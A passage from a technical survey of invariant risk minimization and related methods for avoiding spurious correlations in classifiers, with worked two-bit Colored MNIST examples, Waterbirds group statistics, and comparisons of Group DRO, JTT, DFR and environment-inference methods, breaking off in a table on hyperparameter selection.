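Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. This version is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a predictor uses one cue, which is right with probability $q$, and always outputs a logit of size $a$ in the direction of the cue. With $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, the risk under the logistic loss and its gradient with respect to $w$ are

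$$R = q \ln(1+e^{-a}) + (1-q)\ln(1+e^{a}), \qquad g = a\,(\sigma(a) - q).$$

The gradient is zero when the stated confidence $\sigma(a)$ equals the actual accuracy $q$.

Shape is right 75% of the time in both environments, so its best logit is $\ln(0.75/0.25) = \ln 3 \approx 1.099$ in both, and both gradients are zero. Colour is right 85% of the time on the pooled data, which gives a logit of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.735$. That is too high for the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and too low for the one where it is right 90% of the time. The gradients are $1.735 \times 0.05 \approx 0.087$ and $-0.087$ respectively.

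| | Shape only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.099 | 1.735 |
| Risk where colour is 80% right | 0.562 | 0.509 |
| Risk where colour is 90% right | 0.562 | 0.336 |
| Total risk | 1.125 | 0.845 |
| Sum of squared gradients | 0 | 0.0150 |

Colour's total risk is 0.279 lower than shape's, so shape has the lower IRMv1 objective only if $0.0150\lambda > 0.279$, which requires a penalty weight $\lambda$ above about 19.

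This compares only two fixed predictors, while IRMv1 searches over every function of both bits. ERM's solution adds the shape and colour logits together. Its total risk is 0.709 and its squared gradients sum to only 0.0067, so shape alone achieves a lower IRMv1 objective only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. The shape-only predictor is also never the exact minimum at a finite weight, because adding a small colour logit $\varepsilon$ lowers the total risk by about $0.525\varepsilon$, while the penalty grows only with $\varepsilon^2$. Arjovsky and colleagues drew $\lambda$ from a range of 100 to a million for most of training, which is above both thresholds.

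The example also shows why similar environments are a problem. If colour were right 84% and 86% of the time instead of 80% and 90%, the gap in total risk would be the same, but the penalty would be 25 times smaller, so the threshold would rise from 19 to about 460.

### What IRM achieved on Colored MNIST

IRM averaged 66.9% test accuracy on the real images over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. ERM reached 17.1%, and the ceiling was 75%. IRM's accuracy in the training environments was 70.8%, about four points higher than its test accuracy. Networks trained on grayscale copies had almost no gap of this kind, so the IRM networks probably still used colour to some extent.

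Arjovsky and colleagues checked the invariance directly by plotting how often the label was 1 at each value of the logit, with a separate curve for each environment. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme logits. The researchers suspect those regions had too few examples for the penalty to detect the difference.

They also simulated regression problems with ten causes and ten effects of the target, sometimes with hidden confounders or scrambled inputs. With three training environments, IRM recovered the true weights more accurately than ERM in all eight setups. It also did better than invariant causal prediction, an older method that searches for a subset of the inputs that predicts the target with the same error distribution in every environment.

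These results show that the objective can work when two environments differ in one obvious way. But the 66.9% is probably optimistic because, according to Kamath and colleagues, the network was chosen partly based on test accuracy.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong predictor

A zero penalty does not guarantee invariance. Kamath and colleagues prove this with the same two bits, but with less noise in the labels. Let shape be wrong with probability $\alpha$ in every environment and colour with probability $\beta_e$, code the label and both cues as $+1$ or $-1$, and use squared error. Define $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$. For a predictor $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, where $x_1$ is shape and $x_2$ is colour, the gradient is zero in environment $e$ when

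$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a\, b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e.$$

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves $2 a w_1 w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy it is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the shape-only predictor (or the useless predictor that always outputs zero). The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

This predictor uses colour but has no penalty. It exists whenever $a^2 > 1/2$, which means whenever label noise is below about 14.6%. With the logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues found similar solutions when label noise is below 7.7%.

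In their main example, shape is wrong 10% of the time, and colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The losses are as follows, where "IRMv1 limit" means the solution as $\lambda$ goes to infinity:

| Colour is wrong in | ERM | Exact IRM | IRMv1 limit | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
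| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 selects the solution that uses colour because that solution has a lower training loss, and it then does worse than ERM at test. Adding environments does not help as long as colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each, because the colour-using solution has a zero gradient at every value of $b_e$. This failure comes from restricting the classifier to a scalar. A more flexible classifier would reveal that the same output corresponds to different label frequencies in different environments.

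Accuracy would not reveal this failure, because all three learned predictors choose the class that the shape indicates and so would be 90% accurate even at test. They differ only in how much colour affects their confidence. The original Colored MNIST cannot reveal the failure either, because its 25% label noise is above both thresholds.

The effect was weaker in trained networks than in the algebra. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with random hyperparameters and squared error. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. On the low-noise version, the two did about equally well, although in theory IRMv1 should do worse.

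Finite samples cause a different problem. In any real dataset, shape will by chance predict the label slightly more accurately in one environment than in another, and then no useful predictor is exactly invariant. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the error rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less. As they raised the penalty weight, IRMv1 behaved much as before and then abruptly switched to the predictor that always outputs zero. The weight therefore has to be large enough to stop the model from using colour, but raising it too far can make the model ignore shape as well.

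Even the exact form of IRM can choose badly when more than one predictor is invariant, because it requires the relationship between features and label to stay constant across environments, but not the loss. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two features, each with a stable relationship to the label. A predictor based on the first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while one based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second feature, although at the largest values of $\theta$ that predictor is no better than always outputting zero.

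### Too few environments

In the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance in the training environments extends to all environments if the training environments are numerous and different enough. With $d$ input dimensions and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires at least $d - r + d/r$ training environments, which is 100 for $d = 100$ and $r = 10$. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were enough for Colored MNIST.

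*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives a sharper condition. In its model, each label produces some invariant features, whose distribution is the same in every environment, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose mean and variance change with the environment. All features are Gaussian, and the learner has unlimited data. If the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of environments is greater than $d_e$. Otherwise it relies on environmental features. It may even select a predictor that uses *only* environmental features, because such a predictor can have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

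An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the background is right 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, while a watermark is right 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. Each cue's accuracy changes between environments, but a representation that counts how many of the two cues point to a class is perfectly invariant. When both cues point to the same class, they are right 97.3% of the time in each environment, and when they disagree, the classes are equally likely. A rule based on this count is 85% accurate, which is better than a core feature that is right 75% of the time. Detecting the problem would require an environment that breaks the symmetry between the cues. Colored MNIST avoids the problem because it has one shortcut and two environments, but the background of a photograph can vary in far more ways than most datasets have environments.

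The result is worse with nonlinear features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on almost all training inputs and like ERM on inputs far from them. Its penalty is tiny because the penalty depends only on the training data, but its accuracy is close to zero in an environment where the environmental correlations reverse. They prove that such a predictor exists but do not show that gradient descent will find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the model can in effect memorize where each one lies.

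Recent work mostly accepts these criticisms and tries to compensate for them. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve invariance and overfits when it has few training environments. It extrapolates the IRMv1 penalty across data distributions to imitate a more varied set of environments, and reports improvements in small simulations and with overparameterized networks. Such extrapolation probably cannot help with a shortcut that behaves identically in all the training data, because there is no difference to extrapolate.

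Many datasets have no environment labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes a method called ZIN, which uses auxiliary information about each example to divide the data into environments while it learns the representation. The choice of auxiliary information is important. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance the method is supposed to find.

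### When ERM does as well

IRM has no advantage over empirical risk minimization under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the relationship between the full input and the label does not. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* that both methods then approach the same correct predictor and need about the same number of examples, provided that the model can represent that predictor and that each environment covers the full range of inputs.

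The conclusion changes if the shortcut is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial models that Ahuja and colleagues analyze, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the right predictor. The number of environments IRM needs is again large, growing like $n^p$ for polynomials of degree $p$ in $n$ input dimensions.

They test these predictions with four versions of Colored MNIST:

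- In the original version, the colour depends on the noisy label.
- In the confounded version, the colour depends on whether the label was flipped. It says nothing about the label by itself, but a network that has read the digit can use it to correct for the noise.
- The hybrid version mixes these two mechanisms.
- In the covariate-shift version, the labels have no noise. The colours are random, but images with matching colour and label are more likely to stay in the training set.

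IRM clearly beat ERM in the first three versions, and the two performed similarly in the last. In the confounded version, however, IRM did not produce a useful classifier, since its test error was about 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

In the covariate-shift version, colour matches the label as often as in the original, in both training and testing. A strong, unstable correlation is therefore not enough to give IRM an advantage; the shortcut must also carry information about the label that the core feature lacks.

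IRM can also fail when labels are noise-free. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in data source, reviews a proposed fix for cases in which the invariant features fully determine the label. The fix adds an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about the input the representation can keep. If shape already determines the label, colour is unnecessary, and a tight enough limit should remove it. The fix depends on the core feature being compact, because a shortcut that takes less information to encode could survive instead.

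### Equalizing the risks

Risk extrapolation is the best-known variant of IRM. It drops the division into representation and classifier and compares the losses themselves. Krueger and colleagues introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). Their minimax version, MM-REx, minimizes

$$(1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R^e + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e} R^e,$$

where $m$ is the number of environments. With $\lambda_{\min} = 0$, this is simply the largest training risk, a common objective in robust optimization. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimizing the largest risk is equivalent to ERM with some reweighting of the environments, so it does not find invariant features. In the two-bit example, it prefers colour, whose largest risk is 0.509, to shape, with 0.562.

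The objective favours shape over colour only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is sufficiently negative. For two environments and $\lambda_{\min} = -k$, the objective becomes $R_{\max} + k(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$, which extrapolates the trend between the two risks beyond the larger one. The colour-only predictor's risk rises by 0.173 for every 10-point drop in colour's reliability. The shape predictor therefore has the lower objective once $k$ exceeds about 0.3, which corresponds to an imagined environment where colour is right 77% of the time. $k$ would have to be 7 to represent the actual test environment, where colour is right 10% of the time.

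Krueger and colleagues found a second version, V-REx, simpler, more stable and more effective. It adds the variance of the risks to their sum:

$$\min_\theta \ \sum_e R^e(\theta) + \beta\, \mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(\theta), \dots, R^m(\theta)\big).$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ERM, and a very large $\beta$ makes equal risks the overriding goal. For the two-bit predictors, the variance is 0 for shape and $0.087^2 \approx 0.0075$ for colour, so the shape predictor has the lower objective value when $\beta$ exceeds about 37.

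Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification and propose a small change to its penalty, which Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as taking the square root of the variance. Adding a small colour logit $\varepsilon$ to the shape-only predictor changes the variance only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, but the standard deviation in proportion to $\varepsilon$. In the two-bit example, with a penalty weight above 14, adding even a trace of colour therefore raises the training objective, whereas the V-REx predictor still uses some colour at any finite weight.

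V-REx favors equal risks across environments, which is a different requirement from IRM's and sometimes the wrong one. In the regression example, the noise variance of $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The correct rule $\hat Y = X_1$ therefore has mean squared errors of 10 and 20, so V-REx penalizes it heavily, while the IRM penalty is zero. The same problem would arise with hospitals whose diagnoses differ in reliability. However, *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) reports an argument by REx's creators that it is robust to forms of covariate shift under which IRM can easily fail. V-REx is a reasonable choice if the core feature is about equally predictive in every environment, as in Colored MNIST. It does not solve the problem of having too few environments, because Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to objectives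 of this type.

### Pairs instead of environments

A more direct way to teach a model what to ignore is to show it pairs of inputs that it should treat alike, such as the same bird on two backgrounds. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2026), in *GRIT*, use these pairs with a pretrained network whose features stay fixed. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute the difference $\delta_j$ between the feature vectors of the two inputs in each of the $k$ pairs.
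2. Form the matrix $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \delta_j \delta_j^\top$, which records how much the pairs differ in each direction of the feature space.
3. Find the $r$ directions with the largest differences (the leading eigenvectors) and remove them from all the features.
4. Train a classifier on what remains, with ERM or any other objective.

Suppose that there are only two features, shape and colour, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$. Each pair shows the same digit in both colours, and measurement noise adds variance $s^2$ to both differences. The matrix is then

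$$\begin{pmatrix} s^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 + s^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

on average. Colour has the larger entry however noisy the pairs are, so with $r = 1$ the method removes colour and leaves shape intact. The usual alternative, a consistency penalty, adds a cost for any difference between the two predictions in a pair. With weights $w_1$ on shape and $w_2$ on colour, the cost is proportional to $s^2 w_1^2 + (4 + s^2) w_2^2$. Noise in the pairs therefore makes it suppress shape too.

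Bai and colleagues bound the risk in a new environment, assuming that some linear projection of the features has the same relationship to the label everywhere. The part of the bound that comes from imperfect pairs shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{k}$ once the number of pairs, $k$, exceeds the number of feature dimensions. It also depends on the noise relative to the weakest unstable direction, so a thousand pairs that vary only the background do not remove a shortcut in the foreground. There must be at least as many pairs as unstable directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues have a similar condition on the number of environments, but a new pair is usually much easier to obtain than a new environment.

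Bai and colleagues tested GRIT on versions of Colored MNIST and Waterbirds with added pairs. On both datasets, GRIT raised the average out-of-distribution accuracy of all eight training objectives they tried, and it beat the consistency penalty in 15 of 16 comparisons. On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied the object gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either type alone.

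Choosing $r$ requires validation data, and a value that is too large removes useful features. The method also removes the wrong direction when pairs differ more in a core feature than in a shortcut. This could easily happen with photographs of the same car from different angles if the car's outline changes more than the street behind it.

GRIT also starts with information about the invariance, whereas IRM is meant to find invariances that nobody has specified. Anyone who can make a red and a green copy of every digit already knows that colour is irrelevant, and could train on grayscale images instead. The paired approach is more valuable when the pairs arise without such knowledge, for example when a laboratory images similar tissue samples from one patient with two microscopes. The laboratory then only needs to know that the diagnosis should be the same, not which image properties reveal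 which microscope was used.

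## Methods that use group labels or model errors instead

IRM needs training data already divided into environments. Some other methods instead need a group label for every training image, which for Waterbirds means recording the background as well as the bird. Others use the errors of an ordinary model to find the rare groups. Most of these still need some group labels in the validation set, the held-out data used to choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training.

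### Weighting groups by size

The simplest approach gives each training example a weight that is inversely proportional to the size of its group. With $n$ examples, $m$ groups and $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the weight is $w_g = n/(m\,n_g)$. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, this gives:

| Group | Images | Weight per image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.34 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 6.5 |
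| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 21.4 |

After reweighting, each group has a quarter of the total weight, and one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. A classifier that used only the background would be 50% accurate on the weighted data, compared with 95% on the unweighted data.

Resampling has the same effect on average. It draws from each group with equal probability, so each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times in 4,795 draws. Subsampling discards images until every group has 56, which leaves 224 images, or less than 5% of the data. Balancing the classes requires no group labels, but it leaves the shortcut in place because images with land backgrounds would still carry 95% of the landbirds' weight, and images with water backgrounds 95% of the waterbirds' weight.

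Weighting groups by size ignores how difficult each group is. Sagawa and colleagues found that sampling groups equally raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.7% to 88.0%. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which negation words are a shortcut for contradiction, it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%. There, the network seemed to fit the rarest group at the expense of the others.

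Loss weights also lose most of their effect when a network fits every training example, because any weighted average of near-zero losses is also near zero. This may be why the largest models in the simulations by Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues did badly on the worst group even though every group had equal weight.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) bases the weights on each group's current loss. Its objective is

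$$\min_\theta \max_g \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}[\ell(\theta; x, y)],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the set of training examples in group $g$. Training starts with equal group weights $q_g$ and repeats two steps:

1. Increase the weights of groups with high losses. If $L_g$ is the loss of group $g$ and $\eta$ is a step size, the new weight is $q_g e^{\eta L_g} / \sum_{g'} q_{g'} e^{\eta L_{g'}}$.
2. Update the network by gradient descent, multiplying each example's loss by the weight of its group.

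If four groups had constant losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2, and $\eta = 0.01$, their weights after 100 updates would be 14%, 16%, 28% and 42%. After 500 updates, the last group's weight would be 87%. In real training, the extra weight lowers that group's loss, and weight then shifts to whichever group now has the highest loss.

The choice of groups is crucial. In the two-bit example, minimizing the largest risk over the two *environments* of Colored MNIST favoured colour. Group DRO avoids this because it defines groups by both label and colour. A classifier that uses only colour gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, while one that uses only shape is 75% accurate in all of them.

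Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some fixed set of example weights gives the same solution as Group DRO. This can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. In their counterexample with two data points, the Group DRO solution has a largest loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives a solution with a largest loss of 1.0.

Group DRO still needs strong regularization, because when a network has almost no training loss, there is little left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to this point on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ERM and Group DRO. They then made the penalty on large weights a thousand times stronger than usual, so the networks could no longer fit every training image. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ERM.

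Small groups also overfit more. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's training loss. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

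They chose the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so their results depend on group labels in both training and validation. Some recent methods build on this approach. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) generate four versions of each training image with new backgrounds and train a network to give them similar features. They then apply Group DRO, keeping the group weights equal for the first two epochs. Without this warm-up, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 4.8 points lower, which they attribute to early overfitting on noisy minority images.

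Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, add a penalty to a worst-group loss. They compute the average feature vector of each group. Differences between the averages of groups with the same label but different backgrounds indicate the shortcut direction, and differences between those with the same background but different labels indicate the core direction. The penalty rises when the classifier relies on the shortcut direction and falls when it relies on the core one. Both the worst-group loss and the penalty need group labels for the training set.

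### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first model's errors instead. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of epochs, $T$.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Make a new training set that contains each of these examples $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times and every other example once.
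4. Train a new network on this set with ERM.

If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave the error set empty. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also identifies this overfitting as a way JTT can fail. If the first network stops training too early, its errors are less informative. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when $T$ was between 40 and 60 epochs.

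Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group was in the error set. Combined with the group sizes, their figures imply these approximate counts:

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 |

The error set contains most of the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassifies these because waterbirds are scarce overall. Removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit probably comes from correcting the class imbalance. Replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered that accuracy only to 86.0%. JTT therefore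 seems to work much like reweighting by group, with the first network's errors as a rough substitute for group labels.

JTT still uses group labels to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the other hyperparameters, which Liu and colleagues selected by worst-group validation accuracy. When they used average validation accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. ERM tuned with group labels scored higher than JTT tuned without them, at 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA.

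A small labelled set may be enough. With only 119 validation images from Waterbirds, about 14 of which would show waterbirds on land, JTT still reached 86.9%. With half as many images, its score fell to 76.0%.

Two related methods have the same dependence on validation labels. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second network. If the biased network assigns probability $p_B$ to an example's correct label and the second network assigns $p_D$, the example's weight is $\log p_B / (\log p_B + \log p_D)$. An example with $p_B = 0.1$ and $p_D = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.77, while one with $p_B = 0.99$ and $p_D = 0.8$ gets 0.04.

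CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over a fixed fraction of the training set, the examples with the highest current losses. These examples change during training, whereas JTT's error set stays fixed. This difference may matter, because JTT also did worse on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues updated its error set every 10 or 20 epochs.

### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) leaves most of the network as ERM trained it. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced the method, which has three steps:

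1. Train a network with ERM as usual.
2. Take an equal number of held-out images from each group and compute the features that enter the network's last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer to these features by logistic regression.

In the balanced images, the background does not predict the label, so logistic regression tends to give background features little weight. The method works only if the network has also learned features of the bird.

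The same paper tests this by placing the test birds on plain grey backgrounds. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey backgrounds. For a network trained with no counterexamples, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so learning the shortcut had barely harmed the other networks' ability to recognize birds.

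These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which may have supplied the bird features. A second experiment therefore used networks without pretraining. Each image had an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half, which determined the label. When the top digit matched the label in every training image, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. Logistic regression on the networks' features still reached high worst-group accuracy when the bottom half showed a digit or an item of clothing, but it recovered the core feature less well when the bottom half showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the correlation between the top digit and the label was 95% or 99%, logistic regression came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets.

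ERM features therefore often contain the core feature, although a very easy and perfectly reliable shortcut can keep the network from learning it well. The network may also lose useful information before the last layer. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fits the new classifier to selected features from all layers and reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

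DFR trains its last layer on group-labelled validation images as well as using them to choose hyperparameters, although papers usually list it as needing group labels only for validation. The Waterbirds validation set can supply about 140 images per group. Refitting the last layer to the original training images avoids the need for held-out data but gives significantly worse results.

### Inferring the environments

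IRM could work without environment labels if an algorithm could find a useful way to split the data. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, propose, does this in three steps:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
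3. Train a new model on the inferred environments with IRM or Group DRO.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the shortcut, the split that most violates invariance puts all examples whose shortcut matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In Colored MNIST, colour would match the label 100% of the time in one environment and never in the other, instead of 80% and 90% of the time. Shape would still match the label 75% of the time in both. For the colour-only predictor in the two-bit example, the sum of squared gradients would rise from 0.015 to about 2.2.

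With such a split, IRM hardly needs its penalty. If both environments are weighted equally, colour predicts the label correctly only half the time on average, and the colour-only predictor has a higher total risk than the shape-only predictor (2.06 against 1.12). Much of the benefit may therefore come from reweighting. Creager and colleagues report that IRM had higher test accuracy with the inferred environments than with the original ones.

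The method can fail badly if the reference model relies on the core feature. With only 10% label noise in Colored MNIST, digit shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model's errors would be the flipped labels. If the data were split by those errors, shape would be right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while colour would be right 85% of the time in both. IRM would therefore discard shape and keep colour. The method can still work when the reference model relies partly on the core feature. On Waterbirds, the reference model used both bird and background, and EIIL still improved worst-group accuracy by 18% over ERM.

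Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, give two conditions that the inferred groups must meet. *Falsity exposure* requires any feature that is derived from the shortcuts and predicts the label to predict it better in some groups than in others. *Label balance* requires every group to have the same mix of classes. The two groups that EIIL finds in Colored MNIST meet both conditions. The two it finds in MultiNLI fail label balance, because the ratio of one label to another was 2.87 in one group and 0.17 in the other.

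A second shortcut can break falsity exposure. Suppose colour is right 90% of the time and a patch in the image 80% of the time, independently of each other given the label. A reference model that uses both follows colour whenever they disagree, so EIIL splits the images by whether colour matches the label. The patch is still right 80% of the time in both groups, so an invariant predictor can use it.

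Chen and colleagues confirmed this on handwritten digits with both shortcuts and an accuracy ceiling of 75%. EIIL with the IRM penalty reached 63.6% test accuracy, and giving it the true split into majority and minority examples raised this only to 63.9%. Their method, SCILL, reached 67.5%. It divides the examples by the reference model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within any group, then reweights the groups so that they all have the same class mix. The proof that SCILL works assumes that the reference model uses only shortcuts and that core and spurious features are independent given the label.

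Those scores come from oracle selection, which uses data from the test distribution to choose the model. Chen and colleagues note that the original EIIL experiments also used it. With ordinary in-distribution validation, EIIL scored 50.6%, the same as ERM, while SCILL scored 62.5%. SCILL returned to 67.5% when they used the inferred groups to choose the model, which requires neither group labels nor test data.

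Other successors learn the environments and the predictor together. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) proposes one such method, EDNIL, and describes another, HRM. HRM alternates between clustering the examples and learning an invariant predictor. All of these methods must assume something about the shortcut. Chen and colleagues note that earlier work has proved such knowledge is necessary when environment labels are missing.

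### Recent methods without group labels

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) introduces neural classification trees (NCT), which use no group labels for training or for choosing hyperparameters. The method begins with an ordinary classifier. Training images that it classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch for their class, and the others go to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the process can repeat once. To choose hyperparameters, Garg and colleagues group the validation images by predicted branch and use the lowest accuracy among these groups.

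The method assumes that hard images mostly belong to the rare groups. Suppose that the shortcut matches the label with probability $\rho$, and that the first model's prediction differs from the shortcut with probability $\epsilon$. The share of its errors that come from images with a misleading shortcut is then

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues take $\rho = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, for which the formula gives a share of 72%. The share in JTT's error set was about 46%, because the first network also missed many waterbirds on water. The formula doesn't account for this effect of class imbalance.

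NCT reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA, against 63.3% and 40.3% for ERM. But the background does not predict the label in the Waterbirds validation set, and neither does colour in the validation set of the Colored MNIST version that Garg and colleagues use. Constructing these sets required knowing the shortcut, and a model that relies on it scores lower on them even in average accuracy. The CelebA result is better evidence because that validation set keeps its natural correlation.

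Garg and colleagues classify ExMap as label-free too. It groups images by clustering heatmaps of the regions that influenced an ERM model's predictions. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and infers environments from each network's confident mistakes on the half it did not train on. The easiest way to check whether a method is label-free is to find out what data determined the hyperparameters and stopping point, and whether that data was balanced by group.

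The table summarizes where group labels enter each method.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting or resampling by group | Yes | Yes, to choose regularization and the stopping point | The network does not fit the training set perfectly, and groups are about equally hard |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, for the same choices | The groups separate the shortcut from the label, and regularization is strong |
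| JTT | No | Yes; results collapse without them | The first model's errors are concentrated in the groups where ERM does badly |
| DFR | Not for the features | Yes, and the last layer trains on them | ERM features contain the core feature |
| EIIL | No | Group labels or test-distribution data in practice | The reference model relies mainly on a single shortcut |
| SCILL | No | No, if inferred groups guide model selection | The reference model uses only shortcuts, which are independent of the core feature given the label |
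| NCT | No | No, but some of its validation sets were balanced or uncorrelated | Examples that contradict the shortcut are harder to learn |

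## Choosing hyperparameters and comparing methods

Every method described so far has settings that someone must choose, such as IRM's penalty weight or the length of JTT's first training stage. Researchers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. This works badly when the training data contain a shortcut, because the held-out data contain it too. On Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour is 85% accurate on held-out images from the two training environments, while one that uses only shape is 75% accurate, so this procedure would discard the network that ignores colour. Validation images from the test environment would lead to the right choice, but only by revealing that colour no longer predicts the label in the same way there, which the benchmark is supposed to conceal.

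### Three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three rules for *domain generalization*, the task of predicting well in an environment that is absent from training:

1. **Training-environment validation.** Hold out part of each training environment, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
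2. **Leave-one-environment-out.** For each hyperparameter setting, train one model per training environment, leaving that environment out, and average the accuracies on the left-out environments. Then retrain with the best setting on all of them. This assumes that training and test environments come from a common population of environments.
3. **Oracle selection.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per algorithm, one for each setting, and no early stopping.

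They tested each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn, training on the other two. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM:

| Selection rule | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour right 80% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 72.7 / 72.0 | 73.2 / 73.2 | 10.0 / 10.1 |
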